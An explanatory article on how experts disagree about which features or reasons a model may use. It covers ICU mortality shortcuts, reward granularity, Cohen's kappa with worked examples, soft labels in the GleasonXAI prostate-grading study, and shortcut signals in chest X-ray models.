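# When experts disagree about which reasons a model may use

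## What it means to tell a model which reasons it may use

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as an X-ray, a loan application or a hospital record, into an answer, such as a diagnosis, a score or a paragraph of advice. The people who train or oversee the model usually judge its answers. Some also judge its reasons, which are the features, findings or arguments an answer is based on, and decide which ones the model may keep using. Developers ask specialists for these judgments, and the specialists often disagree.

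*Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (Deasy, Liò and Ercole, 2020) describes a model that estimates, hour by hour, the risk that a patient will die in hospital. The team chose no variables in advance and gave the model every charted event, laboratory result and fluid output from about 21,000 intensive-care stays. With 48 hours of data, it ranks a patient who will die above one who will survive about 85% of the time. Two standard severity scores do so 76% and 72% of the time on similar patients. The team found that a visit from the priest was among the events that strongly signalled death.

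A priest's visit is a real signal that a patient may be about to die. In a separate hospital study that Relias Media reported, chaplains saw 81% of the 246 patients who died in intensive care, typically one day before death. Deasy and colleagues counted such events among the drawbacks of a model that takes in everything, but they thought a ranked list of the model's reasons was a workable remedy, since a clinician could ignore these "tautologies" and look at the next items. However, a clinician who does this still reads a risk estimate that the priest's visit has raised. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, took the visit more seriously, as a spurious correlation that could harm patients. They did not dispute the accuracy figures, but they warned that if visiting habits change, the risk estimates go wrong, and staff may act too slowly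 or do unnecessary things.

### Feedback on reasons and feedback on answers

Reason-level feedback is a judgment about which features, findings or arguments a model may rely on, not whether its answer is right. For the intensive-care model, feedback on answers is what happened to the patient. The priest's visit predicts that outcome well, so more training will only strengthen the model's reliance on it. An objection has to come from someone who examines the reason itself.

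Developers of language models similarly distinguish two kinds of reward, the scores used to train a model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a checker finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one score for each written step of reasoning. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever an automatic checker exists, but they do not identify which step caused a success or failure. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that a model trained on outcome rewards alone can succeed by relying on memorised patterns and surface cues.

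People can agree on an answer and differ on the reason. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how often this happens in a task where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and then explain their choice. The researchers sorted every explanation into one of eight types of reasoning. When all four annotators chose the same answer, two of them shared a type of reasoning only 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. In one item, three annotators agreed that the text contradicted the claim that an author's hunches were unrealistic. Two inferred this from what the author probably knew or had shown, and the third from the fact that the text never called the hunches unrealistic.

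Even a single person can keep an answer while changing the reason for it. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators judge a statement against a written caption and later against the photograph the caption described. In 157 of the 850 paired judgments the team examined, the annotator kept the answer and changed the reason; in 234, both stayed the same. The evidence had also changed, so the new reasons are not a sign of carelessness. Both studies used short English sentences rather than biopsies or loan files, so their percentages should not be applied to specialists. They do show that people can disagree a good deal about reasons even when their recorded answers match.

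Asking people for reasons can produce feedback that is hard to use. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000, with bars showing the weight of each feature, and invited comments. About 45% of the 258 comments had too little detail to use. In the most common kind of useful comment, crowdworkers asked for a weight to go up or down ("marital status should be weighted somewhat less"). They usually mentioned a single feature and gave no figure, so a developer would still have to decide how much to change the weight. Less often, they asked for a feature to be removed, added or reversed in direction.

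Some specialists may be unable to state their reasons. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes ten materials experts who each compared the same 200 pairs of band structures, which are diagrams of the energies that electrons can have in a material. An automatic score had also picked a winner in each pair. If two experts departed from the score only through independent mistakes, at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other at the rate e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁), which is 32% if both rates are 20%. The actual disagreement was lower for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts. They were departing from the score on the same band structure pairs more often than chance would produce, by a criterion "they can apply but cannot write down". A scheme that accepts only written reasons would lose that knowledge.

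An expert judging a model's reasons usually looks at a display, such as a heat map or a list of weights, that a second program has computed from the model. *Evaluating Explainability*, a 2026 framework for medical imaging, distinguishes plausibility, how well a display fits expert knowledge, from fidelity, how well it fits what the model does. A display that highlights patient information in the background of a scan would look absurd to a doctor but could still accurately show what a flawed model uses. A display that looks right but misrepresents the model is more dangerous, because it leads the expert to approve a reason the model never used. Few studies have experts check explanations thoroughly. A 2026 review of AI for kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found no study of an explained model in which clinicians had comprehensively validated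 the explanations.

### How the feedback reaches a model

An expert's remark affects a model only when a developer converts it into a change in training. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, sorted the options by what the developer changes: the data, the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) or the range of models that training can produce. In one of their examples, a lawyer reviews a model that predicts reoffending and remarks that some factor usually matters little. The developer, rather than the lawyer, then chooses how to act on the remark, and could either generate extra training data in which the factor no longer correlates with the outcome or add a term to the loss that discourages sensitivity to the factor.

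The bluntest way to stop a model from using a feature is to remove it from the input. A gentler way is to keep the feature but penalise reliance on it during training. The overview *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes many variants of this second approach.

Developers can also build the experts' vocabulary into the model. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether each of a short list of named concepts is present, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might look for a striped chest and a white throat before it names the species. If it misses the stripes, a user can switch that concept on and the model recalculates its answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of the idea, with 705 participants in all. In the first, people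 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Those without help were right 76% of the time, those who saw only the model's verdict 81%, and those who also saw its concepts 83%, whether or not they could edit them. The differences among the groups with help were too small to draw conclusions from. On the emails that the model got wrong, however, people who could see but not edit the concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the verdict. Across both studies, the benefits depended on several conditions, including that the concepts were easy to identify, which may not hold where experts dispute what they see.

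When a model writes out its reasoning, graders can score the steps, which is the process reward described above. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that these scores often expose errors that a correct final answer hides. But they are harder to collect than scores for answers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model can exploit them more easily if the scoring is badly specified.

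### Four questions about a reason

When experts quarrel over a reason, they may be quarrelling about quite different things.

Experts may disagree about whether the feature is present. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two veterinary eye specialists of similar experience who examined the same 60 dogs for an abnormal drainage angle in the eye. On 7 of the 60 left eyes, one specialist called the abnormality severe and the other did not. Someone has to settle whether a dog has a severe abnormality before experts can debate what a model should conclude from it.

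Experts who see the same feature may still disagree about whether it bears on the outcome, which can mean either that it goes with the outcome in the data, and so predicts it, or that it helps to cause it. The priest's visit predicts death but does not cause it. Abgrall and colleagues also give the case for admitting features of this kind. Some improve accuracy without any clear causal link, and doctors already use a commercial index that forecasts low blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pulse wave, though its output has no straightforward physiological explanation. Prediction is enough as long as the hospital works as it did when the data were collected. The missing causal link matters once routines change or staff start to act on the feature itself. Specialists also do not always accept explanations of how features affect a model's predictions. In *Disease Progression of Hypertrophic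 Cardiomyopathy*, a 2022 study of an inherited heart disease, researchers asked experts whether they agreed with statements about how each feature affected a prediction. Average agreement was 0.73 for the predicted severity of symptoms and 0.52 for the width of the left ventricle.

Whether a feature is fair to use is a separate question from whether it predicts the outcome. In the income experiment, one participant was "not sure why females would be rated negatively". Sex may well have predicted income in those data, so better statistics would not have resolved the objection. Ghai and colleagues observed that people differ widely on whether a model may fairly use a demographic feature at all.

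Finally, a reason may be unlawful. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by marital status. A credit analyst may be right that married applicants repay more reliably, but a compliance lawyer will still remove the variable. Lawyers argue mostly about variables that the statute does not list.

A legitimate reason is one that passes whichever of these tests apply. Passing one is little indication of passing the others, because each test needs different evidence, such as a second look at the image, a study of outcomes, an argument about values or a reading of the law. Marital status appears on a loan form and may predict repayment, but the law excludes it. The priest's visit is on the record, predicts death and breaks no law, but it would stop working as a predictor if the chaplains changed their rounds. If a reviewer can only mark a reason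 "acceptable" or "not acceptable", nobody can tell afterwards which of these objections the reviewer had.

One kind of feature that often causes trouble is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the answer in the training data but is not the evidence the task is meant to rest on. Chen and colleagues mention an image model that detects a tennis racket by finding the tennis player. It will do well on photographs of matches and badly on a racket in a shop window. Whether a signal counts as a shortcut depends on what the task is meant to rest on, and experts can differ about that too. A priest's visit to a patient is fair evidence if the task is only to forecast deaths on one ward, but it is a shortcut if the task is to assess the patient's physical state.

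A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden or unmeasured one. First names carry information about sex, so a lender who deletes the column for sex but keeps the names has not removed all of that information. The priest's visit is probably also a proxy for the family's and nurses' belief that the patient is dying, which no instrument measures. The main weakness of dropping an input is that the model may recover most of its content from the inputs that remain.

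### Measuring how far experts agree

Before a developer acts on experts' judgments, it helps to know their inter-rater agreement, which is the extent to which people who judge the same items independently give the same judgments. The most obvious measure, the percentage of items on which they match, can mislead because two people who say "no" to nearly every item will match on nearly every item, whatever the items are.

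Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_c for the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each person says yes and no. Then

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and it can fall below 0. Suppose two readers examine 100 images for a common finding.

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
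|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reader A: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They match on 80 images, so p_o is 0.80. Each says yes half the time, so by chance they would both say yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the images and both say no on another 0.25, which makes p_c 0.50. Kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

Now the same readers look for a rare finding.

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
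|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reader A: no | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 90 images, more than before. But each says no 93% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), about 0.23. It is low because, as the table shows, at least one reader reported the finding in 12 images, but both reported it in only 2 of those.

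The data on dogs' eyes show the same pattern. The two specialists agreed on 88% of left eyes, but kappa was 0.18 because there was only one eye that both called severe. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, while keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. When severe cases are rare, a few disagreements can change kappa greatly, but rarity alone doesn't lower it. Severe cases were also uncommon among the right eyes, but the specialists disagreed on only one eye of 58 and kappa was 0.91.

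Many of the reasons reviewers most want to police are rare. A model may rely on a stray mark in the image, or on a patient's religion, in only a few cases per hundred. Two reviewers can then agree on 90% of all cases and still disagree about most of the cases in which either of them saw the problem. In the second table, a developer who trained on reader A's seven reports would teach the model five that reader B rejects. A more direct measure of agreement on the finding itself is the share of all "yes" verdicts, from either reader, that the other reader matched. It is 80% in the first table and 4 out of 14, or 29%, in the second. For severe left eyes among the dogs, it was 22%.

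Experts can have a low kappa even when they are not guessing. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, from 2024, reviews the main criticisms of kappa. Two readers may both say no to most images because the finding is in fact absent, but the formula still attributes much of that agreement to chance. Kappa therefore tends to understate agreement on rare categories. The labels often attached to kappa values ("slight", "good", "excellent") rest on somewhat arbitrary cut-offs, and comparing the kappa of a rare reason with that of a common one is risky. Publishing the full table avoids most of these problems.

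With more than two raters, researchers commonly use Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles missing ratings and ordered or numerical scales. A rater may want to give several reasons for one item, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) extends Fleiss' kappa to allow this. It recommends checking the contribution of each category, because overall agreement can be high even when the raters hardly agree on one category.

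None of these statistics shows who is right, or which of the four questions divided the raters. The ten materials experts agreed with one another more than independent errors would explain, and a developer who trusted the automatic score would have called their shared judgment a mistake. The statistics also don't show what a developer should do next, which Chen and colleagues raised as an open problem in 2022. Several experts may give contradictory feedback about one model, and every way of combining it is "value-laden", since it may favour some experts over others or settle ties in a way that leaves some under-represented. A developer can take a vote under some rule, or keep a soft label that preserves the share of experts behind each view. If two intensive-care doctors disagree over the priest's visit, there is no majority to follow, and leaving the model as it is gives one of them what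 they asked for.

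## Prostate cancer grading: pathologists who see different patterns

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands under a microscope. The more a cancer loses the gland structure of healthy tissue, the more aggressive it tends to be. The Gleason system, which Donald Gleason developed in 1974, assigns numbers to patterns of gland structure, and pathologists now use three of them. In pattern 3, the cancer still forms separate glands. In pattern 4, the glands merge, lose their outline or become sieve-like (cribriform). In pattern 5, the glands are mostly gone, and the cells lie in solid groups, in cords or singly. The Gleason score adds the most widespread pattern to the highest one, so it runs from 6 (3 + 3) to 10 (5 + 5).

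The line between patterns 3 and 4 influences whether doctors treat a cancer or just monitor it, but pathologists often disagree about where a sample falls. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test set for grading models, reports that agreement between observers usually has a kappa of 0.43 to 0.67. They mostly disagree about whether a feature is present. Two pathologists can agree that merged glands mean pattern 4 and still disagree about whether the glands in front of them have merged.

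### Three levels of reasons

*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) describes GleasonXAI, a model that names the tissue features behind each grade. To train it, the researchers recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience. The images showed 1,015 tissue cores, small discs of tissue that laboratories mount in grids on a slide.

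The team first needed a shared vocabulary, so they worked with an experienced urological pathologist to split a published description of the Gleason patterns into short, separate phrases. They then updated the wording at the request of a panel of nine specialists. The top level of the vocabulary has the three grade patterns, the second has nine "explanations", such as cribriform glands, and the third has 32 "sub-explanations", such as glands with a ragged, poorly defined edge.

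Pathologists first outlined the area of each grade, unless an older dataset already supplied the outlines. Three other pathologists then received each image with its outlines and independently marked the features that explained the grade. They could choose a phrase from another grade, or write their own if none fitted. The team converted anything they wrote to the nearest phrase in the vocabulary, so the training data could not include a reason that the vocabulary lacked.

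The pathologists agreed less as the reasons became more specific. At least two of the three gave a pixel the same grade in 97.5% of cases, the same explanation in 86.4% and the same sub-explanation in 67.8%. All three agreed on 61%, 45% and 30% of pixels, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because unmarked tissue counted as "benign", and much of it lay outside the outlines the pathologists had received, where they had nothing to explain.

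In their preprint of the same title, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2024) report a kappa for each explanation, based on whether each pathologist used it anywhere in an image.

| Pattern | Explanation | Kappa, all images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Individual glands | 0.71 |
| 3 | Compressed glands | 0.15 |
| 4 | Poorly formed glands | 0.53 |
| 4 | Cribriform glands | 0.43 |
| 4 | Glomeruloid glands (resembling the kidney's filters) | 0.33 |
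| 5 | Solid groups of tumour cells | 0.55 |
| 5 | Cords | 0.53 |
| 5 | Comedonecrosis (dead cells in the centre of a tumour nest) | 0.35 |
| 5 | Single cells | 0.18 |

When the team instead averaged the kappas from each trio of pathologists, the result was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands. The published article's text swaps the two lowest values, giving 0.145 for single cells and 0.180 for compressed glands. Either way, agreement on both was only a little better than chance.

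At the finest level, kappa was 0.58 for "single, individual atypical glands separated from each other" but 0.02 for glands lying very close together and 0.02 for well-formed glands with evenly distributed openings. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the pathologists chose to mention, since picking the first phrase did not mean denying the other two. The pathologists could attach several phrases to one area, but the training data kept only one per pixel from each of them because later drawings overwrote earlier ones. Asking for a yes or no on every phrase would have distinguished features a pathologist did not see from those they saw but did not mention, though it would have taken much more work.

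### From three drawings to one label

A model needs a single training target for each pixel, so someone has to merge the drawings. Mittmann and colleagues merged the grade outlines with STAPLE, a method from *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004). STAPLE treats the drawings as imperfect copies of one unseen true outline. It estimates that outline and each rater's performance together, repeating the calculation until the results are stable (*Improved Estimation of Cardiac Function Parameters*). Performance means sensitivity, the share of the true region that the rater marked, and specificity, the share of everything else that the rater left unmarked.

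Suppose one rater scores 0.9 on both measures, two others score 0.6, and the region covers half the image. The first rater marks a pixel and the others do not. If the pixel belongs to the region, the probability of those three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it does not, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The pixel therefore belongs to the region with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, so the reliable rater's verdict prevails over those of the two weaker ones. The documentation of ITK, a software library for medical images, describes this method as averaging that allows for experts' systematic biases. STAPLE's weakness is that it assumes a single truth, so if two different readings of a gland are both sound, it counts one of them as a mistake.

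Merging the grade outlines also failed in 19 images, where the results were too small or fragmented to be biologically meaningful. A member of the team replaced them with the closest drawing by a single pathologist. The pathologists disagreed more about the explanations, and the team decided that neither STAPLE nor majority voting would give usable labels for those. The team kept the votes instead, and trained some models on majority labels for comparison.

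When two pathologists mark a pixel as poorly formed glands and a third marks it as cribriform glands, a hard label records only the majority choice, so poorly formed glands get 1 and cribriform glands get 0. A soft label records the share of pathologists who chose each, 2/3 and 1/3. If all three choose different explanations, there is no majority and training on hard labels has to skip the pixel, which happened for 13.6% of the tissue. In the first example, the pathologists agree about the grade because both explanations belong to pattern 4, so a dataset that stored only grades would not show their disagreement.

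The labels affect the model through the loss function. Cross-entropy, the most common choice, is

L = −Σ y_c ln p_c

where y_c is the label's value for explanation c and p_c is the probability that the model gives it. The table shows the loss for the example pixel under four possible predictions.

| Poorly formed / cribriform | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.54 |
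| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Because training lowers the loss, the hard label pushes the model towards certainty that the majority is right. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the split in the vote, and near-certainty is the worst prediction in the table.

Cross-entropy adds up pixels, so common features dominate it. The team's other loss function starts from the Dice score, a measure of overlap between two areas. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Macro Dice calculates this for each class separately and takes the average. The team adapted it to vote shares:

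SoftDiceLoss = 1 − (1/C) Σ_c [ 2 Σ p·y / Σ (p + y) ]

C is the number of classes, and the inner sums run over all pixels. The full formula adds a small constant to prevent division by zero. The formula gives a feature that covers 1% of the tissue the same weight as one that covers 40%.

### How much the soft labels helped

A model trained on explanations can also be scored on grades by adding up the probabilities of the explanations that belong to each grade. Scored this way, cross-entropy models reached a Macro Dice of 0.625 when trained on soft labels and 0.168 when trained on majority labels. Mittmann and colleagues present this difference as their clearest evidence for soft labels.

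The full results in the preprint by Mittmann and colleagues make the contrast look less convincing. On the explanations themselves, the same two sets of models scored 0.348 and 0.314, a gap that seems too small to explain the large one on grades. Two pathologists who agree on an explanation also agree on the grade, so a model that gets a pixel's explanation right should nearly always get its grade right too. Yet the models trained on majority labels classified 61% of pixels correctly by explanation and only 37% by grade. Their score of 0.168 on grades is also close to 0.131, the score for giving every pixel the same grade. Something probably went wrong when these models' probabilities were added up, and it may have little to do with minority opinions. Majority labels did much better with an ordinary Dice loss, reaching 0.610 on grades, though results varied widely between training runs. SoftDiceLoss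 reached 0.711. On explanations, the two were almost level at 0.358 and 0.367. The evidence supports a modest advantage for soft labels, but the fourfold gap on grades looks like an artifact of one set-up.

The other main result compares training on explanations with training directly on grades. With SoftDiceLoss, a model trained on explanations scored a Dice of 0.713 on grades, against 0.691 for a model trained on grades. But SoftDiceLoss was the weakest choice for training on grades. Models trained on grades with cross-entropy reached 0.725 with majority labels and 0.736 with soft ones. The model trained on explanations therefore scored about 0.02 lower than the best alternative, which is a small loss for a model whose reasons a pathologist can inspect. The test set held only about 150 cores, and each figure averages three training runs.

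All these Dice scores measure agreement with the majority vote and exclude pixels without a majority. A model therefore cannot score higher by correctly predicting that a third of the experts disagreed.

### Reasons given after the answer

Pathologists normally examine the glands and then assign a grade, but in this study they saw a grade first and then explained it. They could disagree with it, and did so mostly at the borders between patterns 3 and 4 and between 4 and 5. Their kappas for the three grade patterns ran from 0.68 to 0.79, above the usual range for Gleason grading. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, but seeing the same earlier grade probably explains some of the difference. It also narrowed their choice of reasons, since a pathologist who sees an area marked as pattern 4 will look first at the phrases for pattern 4. Without the grade, they would probably have agreed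 even less on reasons.

Knowing the answer had a worse effect in a study of skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) asked 14 dermatologists to explain the diagnoses of 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles). The team told the dermatologists the biopsy-confirmed diagnoses so that no data would be lost to misdiagnoses. The dermatologists chose their reasons from a list, which for nevi included "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. Looking like a melanoma is not evidence that a mole is harmless, so only someone who already knows that it is harmless can give this reason.

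One dermatologist chose "melanoma simulator" as a reason for most of the nevi. The team had merged the annotations by union, so a reason counted if anyone gave it. As a result, "melanoma simulator" became the model's most common explanation for a nevus, and many of the clinicians who later tested the system rejected it. Majority voting loses reasons that few people give, but a union gives one person's habit the same weight in the training data as a reason everyone gave. A soft label would have recorded the dermatologist's choice as one vote among two or more.

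In the later test, 116 clinicians diagnosed the images themselves and chose reasons from the same list. For the same image, two clinicians' reasons overlapped by 0.28 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The model's overlap with the clinicians was 0.27. It agreed with them about as little as they agreed with each other, so Chanda and colleagues overstate the match when they call the model strongly aligned with clinicians. Seeing the model's reasons as well as its diagnosis raised the clinicians' trust in it by about 18%. Their accuracy went from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

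Researchers can also ask experts for both a diagnosis and the reasons for it. *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova, 2023) used 524 photographs that eight dermatologists had diagnosed and explained. It compared the dermatologists' drawings with heat maps from 11 standard image models, and the overlap scores, calculated much like Dice, were between 0.35 and 0.46. This study also merged the drawings by union, so a model that concentrated on the one area that all eight dermatologists marked would lose points for ignoring areas that only one of them marked.

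Comparing reasons across datasets requires a common vocabulary. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) mapped 20,411 records from four skin datasets to one list of 48 visible signs. For two of the datasets, a language model extracted the signs from experts' written descriptions, and the team warns that this tends to confuse unmentioned signs with absent ones. The team also found that a program sorting the records into nine broad disease groups could drop 8 of the 48 signs without a significant loss by one measure of accuracy, and up to 18 by another. Because the signs overlap in what they reveal, two dermatologists who cite different signs may both have enough evidence for the same broad diagnosis.

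### Reasons that rarely win a vote

GleasonXAI almost never gave comedonecrosis, glomeruloid glands or single cells as its most likely explanation. These three were the rarest explanations in the data and among the most disputed. For each of them, and for compressed glands, 88% to 95% of the marked pixels were marked by only one pathologist. Missing comedonecrosis matters because pathologists must look for it when they assess a patient's risk.

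Better training alone would not solve this. Suppose a model learns the votes perfectly and gives comedonecrosis a probability of 1/3 wherever one pathologist in three saw it. If the other two saw solid groups of tumour cells, a display of only the most likely explanation will show solid groups, and the user will never see the minority view even though the model learned it. Mittmann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest displaying every explanation above some threshold, or using conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. They left both for future work.

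A November 2026 follow-up, *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* by Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, had the same shortage. They reused the GleasonXAI annotations and trained their system on the share of the three pathologists who had marked each tissue feature. The system describes each small patch of tissue with 2,048 numerical features, of which about 48 are active at a time, and links 69 of them to named explanations. It produces no maps for compressed glands, glomeruloid glands or single cells, because two pathologists agreed on them in too few places. The comedonecrosis map is the weakest. It ranks a patch with comedonecrosis above one without it 72% of the time, compared with 95% for the cords map. When the team repeated the training, the comedonecrosis figure varied between 72% and 86%, while the other five maps hardly changed.

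This team also tested whether the grades depend on the named explanations. They switched off the features for one pattern at a time and counted how many patches the model still assigned to that pattern. Pattern 3 lost 98% of its patches and pattern 5 lost 90%, far more than with random sets of equally active features switched off. Pattern 4 lost only 49%, so about half of its patches keep their grade for reasons outside the vocabulary, perhaps including glomeruloid glands. A pathologist who approves cribriform and poorly formed glands as grounds for pattern 4 has approved only part of what this model uses. GleasonXAI avoids this problem by building each grade from the named explanations alone.

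### What a minority vote means

A vote share of 1/3 looks the same whether the third pathologist was unsure, made a mistake or gave a second valid reading of the tissue. A developer would want to make the model less confident in the first case, correct the mistake in the second, and show both readings in the third.

Some of the disagreement in GleasonXAI is only about where a region's boundary lies. Among pixels on which all three pathologists differed, 65% had one vote for benign tissue, and the other two votes were usually for different explanations of the same grade. Mittmann and colleagues attribute part of this to one pathologist drawing a tighter outline that left the pixel out.

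In other cases, two different readings both seem valid. At least one pathologist marked solid groups of tumour cells on 55% of the pixels that carried a comedonecrosis label. Comedonecrosis can occur inside a solid group, so the two labels can both be true, and splitting a single probability between them misrepresents what the pathologists saw. A separate yes-or-no output for each explanation would suit such cases better.

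Some of the disagreement also appears to come from error or differing conventions. The kappa for comedonecrosis was 0.85 in one trio of pathologists and slightly below zero in others. If the tissue were ambiguous, agreement should have been similarly low in every trio. But the comparison is weak because the trios saw different images, few of which contained comedonecrosis.

Three votes are also too few to estimate how opinion divides. If one pathologist in ten would mark a feature, a random group of three includes at least one who would 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). If half of all pathologists would mark it, all three agree 25% of the time. One vote out of three could therefore reflect a rare opinion or an even split. Mittmann and colleagues recommend more pathologists per image for this reason.

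Some teams remove disputed images. *Semantic Segmentation-Driven Image-Level Diagnosis of Liver Cancers* (2026) describes a dataset in which four pathologists marked each image, and images with low agreement (measured by kappa) were excluded from the main set. In one excluded image, the model's diagnosis was correct and the area it marked closely matched those drawn by two pathologists, while the other two had marked entirely different areas. Excluding such images makes the labels cleaner, but test scores then measure performance only on cases where experts already agree.

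A second kind of evidence, such as an antibody stain, can sometimes settle who was right. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026) describes how annotators labelled new test images for the MIDOG 2025 challenge, a competition on finding dividing cells. They washed the ordinary stain out of each slide and applied an antibody that marks cell division, and a third expert decided the cases that remained in dispute. The antibody also marks cells so early in division that they show no distinctive features in the ordinary image. A pathologist who saw no dividing cell there read the image correctly, even though the cell was dividing. Training a model to find such cells from the ordinary image would require information the image may not contain.

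Gleason patterns are defined by the arrangement of glands, so a stain for dividing cells cannot settle disagreements about them. Patient outcomes are a possible check. In *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images*, five pathologists sorted groups of images without knowing the risk levels an AI system had assigned, and their order closely matched the system's. They found mostly pattern 3 in the low-risk group, mixtures of 3 and 4 in the intermediate groups, and patterns 4 and 5 in the high-risk group. Evidence of this kind can show that a pattern bears on the course of the disease, but not whether a particular gland is cribriform when pathologists disagree.

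## Chest X-rays: which signals count as evidence of disease

The disputed signal on a chest X-ray is often something anyone can see, such as a plastic tube or the word "portable" in a corner. Radiologists disagree about whether a model that looks for disease may use it, whereas pathologists who argue about a cribriform gland disagree about what is on the slide.

### Models that recognise the hospital or the treatment

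Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled with pneumonia in 34.2% of cases, compared with only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on new ones from all three systems. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks an X-ray with the disease above one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

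| Test films | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did much better on the mixture than on either half, because knowing which hospital a film came from helps with the mixture. Ranking the mixed films by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. A second model correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the films from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the model could usually identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH films into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

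Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana films. The rise is clear, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the Indiana films included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

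A treatment can mislead a model in the same way. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a detector trained on the NIH films. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then recorded which films showed one. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC was still 0.87, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. The detector therefore performed worst on the patients who most needed it, since an untreated collapse can kill and a treated one is usually benign.

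Newer and larger models still have this weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models that had learned from X-rays together with written reports, and all six did better on films with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in one of the six, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. However, a program had supplied some of their drain labels, and they found drains on three films it had labelled drain-free. Such errors mix the two groups, so the true gap may be larger.

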